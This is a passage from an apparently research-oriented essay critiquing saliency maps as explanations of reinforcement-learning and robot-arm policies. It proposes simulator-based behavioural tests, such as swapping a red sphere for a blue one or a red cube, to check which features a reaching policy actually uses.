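The strongest argument for saliency maps is that they help researchers find things to test. Few people would have thought of altering the score in Amidar if the maps had not highlighted it. The maps also take little compute because they need no further training. Dai and colleagues found that a baseline made from ordinary camera frames removes some artefacts.

Rosynski, Kirchner and Valdenegro-Toro (2020), in *Are Gradient-based Saliency Maps Useful in Deep Reinforcement Learning?*, describe finding programming errors in their network for the submarine game Seaquest. The network scored about as well as a comparable one, so the game score would not have exposed the errors. Guided Backpropagation produced strong but chaotic gradients in the part of the network that estimates value, which led the researchers to two wrongly connected sections.

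They also argue that the criticism by Adebayo and colleagues does not apply to reinforcement learning, but their evidence is weaker here. They judged the maps by inspecting pictures and report no weight-randomisation test. One of their methods, which combines Grad-CAM with guided gradients, gave interpretable maps after 325 episodes, whereas the rewards showed no sign of learning until about 1,500. They count this as an advantage because it could reveal early that a network is learning. But an edge detector would also give a clear picture that early. Comparing these maps with those of an untrained network would have helped show whether they reflected learning or only edges in the image.

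Rosynski and colleagues also used maps to infer that one Seaquest agent had memorised a strategy of staying at one depth and ignoring fish elsewhere. They expected the agent to cope badly if the game changed. Sending fish along new routes would test this sensible hypothesis.

### Newer tests

No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have repeated the experiments of Atrey and colleagues on a reaching policy. The closest work in reinforcement learning is *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, which uses object-level averages and behavioural tests partly in response to their criticism. It also repeats its main results with other saliency methods, and acknowledges that saliency alone can't establish whether a policy uses a feature.

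For vision-language-action models, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Interpretability*, blur random combinations of image regions and measure how much the predicted action changes. They then calculate what share of the most influential regions lies in irrelevant parts of the scene:

$$\text{nuisance mass ratio} = \frac{\text{number of influential regions in irrelevant areas}}{\text{number of influential regions}}$$

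They report that this ratio predicts how well a policy generalises to new environments. However, they measured the influence of each region on recorded data, without executing the altered movements. The ratio also depends on the size of the irrelevant area. If influential regions were scattered at random over an image that was 80% background, the ratio would average 0.8. And a policy that steered towards anything red would have a low ratio in any scene where only the target was red.

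A faithfulness test for reaching agents needs a fair comparison, like the one in *Attention Without Grounding* (2026), a study of models that interpret medical images. The study measures how well a heatmap overlaps the correct region and compares this with the overlap for shifted, distant and differently sized boxes. It also covers patches of the image to check whether the highlighted ones affect the output. Every vision-language model failed at least one of the study's three tests, while classifiers trained on chest X-rays passed all of them.

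### A test for reaching agents

These studies suggest the following procedure for a claim about a reaching policy:

1. Write the claim as a prediction about where the arm will go, and decide in advance which result would refute it.
2. Change one object in the simulator and let the simulator draw the image. Make the change before the episode begins, so that the policy's memory contains nothing from the original scene.
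3. Run whole episodes on the same list of targets, with several policies trained from different seeds.
4. Repeat the episodes with an irrelevant change of the same size.
5. Compare the success rates and record which object the arm approached.

Whole episodes matter because later movements can correct an error or add to it. If $p_{\text{irrelevant}}$ and $p_{\text{relevant}}$ are the success rates after the two changes, the effect is

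$$E = p_{\text{irrelevant}} - p_{\text{relevant}}$$

For example, if a policy reaches 95% of the targets after the irrelevant change and 40% after the relevant one, the effect is 55 percentage points. Comparing the 40% with the success rate in the standard scene would also count any drop that an arbitrary change causes.

The test needs little computation. With five seeds and the 80 Fetch targets, testing one version of the scene takes 400 episodes, or at most 8,000 time steps, while training a single policy can take 20 million.

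### Does the agent find its target by colour?

Suppose a saliency map highlights the red sphere. The map is equally consistent with the agent finding its target by colour and with the agent finding it by shape. The table shows what to expect in each case.

| Scene | Uses colour | Uses shape | Needs both | Can use either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch of table changes colour | reaches target | reaches target | reaches target | reaches target |
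| Target becomes a blue sphere | misses | reaches target | misses | reaches target |
| Target becomes a red cube | reaches target | misses | misses | reaches target |
| Blue sphere and red cube together | goes to cube | goes to sphere | no reliable choice | may go to either |

Recolouring the patch of table is the irrelevant change, and it should alter the image as much as recolouring the target does. Turning a pure red pixel blue changes two colour channels by 1 each, for a squared distance of 2. Turning a mid-grey pixel blue changes three channels by 0.5 each, for a squared distance of 0.75. A grey patch therefore needs about 2.7 times as many pixels as the target. The shapes should also cover the same area of the image, because a cube as wide as the sphere covers about 27% more when seen face-on.

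The scene with both the blue sphere and the red cube is the most informative. If the agent misses the blue sphere when it appears alone, the policy may rely on the color red, or the unfamiliar object may have disrupted its behavior. If the agent goes to the red cube when both are present, disruption is an unlikely explanation.

Each layout should be run twice, with the two objects swapped the second time. An agent that always goes to the same place will then choose red exactly half the time. The objects should also be more than 20 cm apart, so that the arm can't be within 10 cm of both. On the Fetch, this means placing them near opposite ends of the target area.

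Researchers should report the result separately for each seed, because episodes from the same policy aren't independent evidence about training. If each of the five policies were equally likely to favour red or the sphere's shape, all five would favour red with probability 1/32.

On the Fetch, a success rate near 50% with the blue sphere could mean that the policy no longer responds to the target, because an arm that always goes to the middle of the target area reaches almost half the targets.

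Dai and colleagues' distractor tests give the colour claim some support. With distractors at nine positions, the red cube did more harm than the yellow sphere in all eight groups of policies. But yellow has the same value as red in the red channel, the target was still present, and the results don't include where the arm went. Comparing the red cube with the blue sphere would be a cleaner test.

This procedure tests a claim about the policy, so it can't by itself validate the saliency method that suggested the claim. To validate the method, a researcher would have to repeat the procedure with many objects and policies and check whether objects with more saliency also have larger effects. Dai and colleagues found that saliency maps often didn't match success rates, but they compared too few maps to measure the relationship.

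### A heatmap claim without a behavioural test

In *Perception Stitching*, Jian, Lee and colleagues (2024) show how easily a heatmap can be taken as an explanation. They trained robot policies by imitation, then combined the image-processing part of one policy with the rest of another. In a simulated cube-lifting task with new camera positions, their method succeeded in 93% of trials, compared with 36% for an earlier method.

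Researchers used Grad-CAM to explain why their policy worked better than an earlier method. In the view from the robot's hand, the heatmap highlighted the cube for their policy and the desk for the earlier method. They concluded that their policy works better because it can pay attention to the regions that matter. In the Grad-CAM analysis, they did not change the scene to test this conclusion.

Their own measurements suggest another explanation for the odd heatmap. In a pushing task, the parts combined in the earlier method represented images in incompatible ways. The same mismatch in the lifting task could produce the odd heatmap and make a policy fail even if its image-processing part had located the cube correctly. The heatmaps also explain the likelihood of actions from the training data, which may not be the actions a failing policy takes.

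A simulator could test the attention claim. If the failing policy depends on the highlighted part of the desk, changing the desk's texture there should alter the robot's movements more than an equally large change elsewhere. If the policy doesn't respond to the cube, moving the cube should leave the robot's path unchanged. If the path shifts with the cube but the robot still misses, the policy has located the cube and the problem is in how it uses that information.
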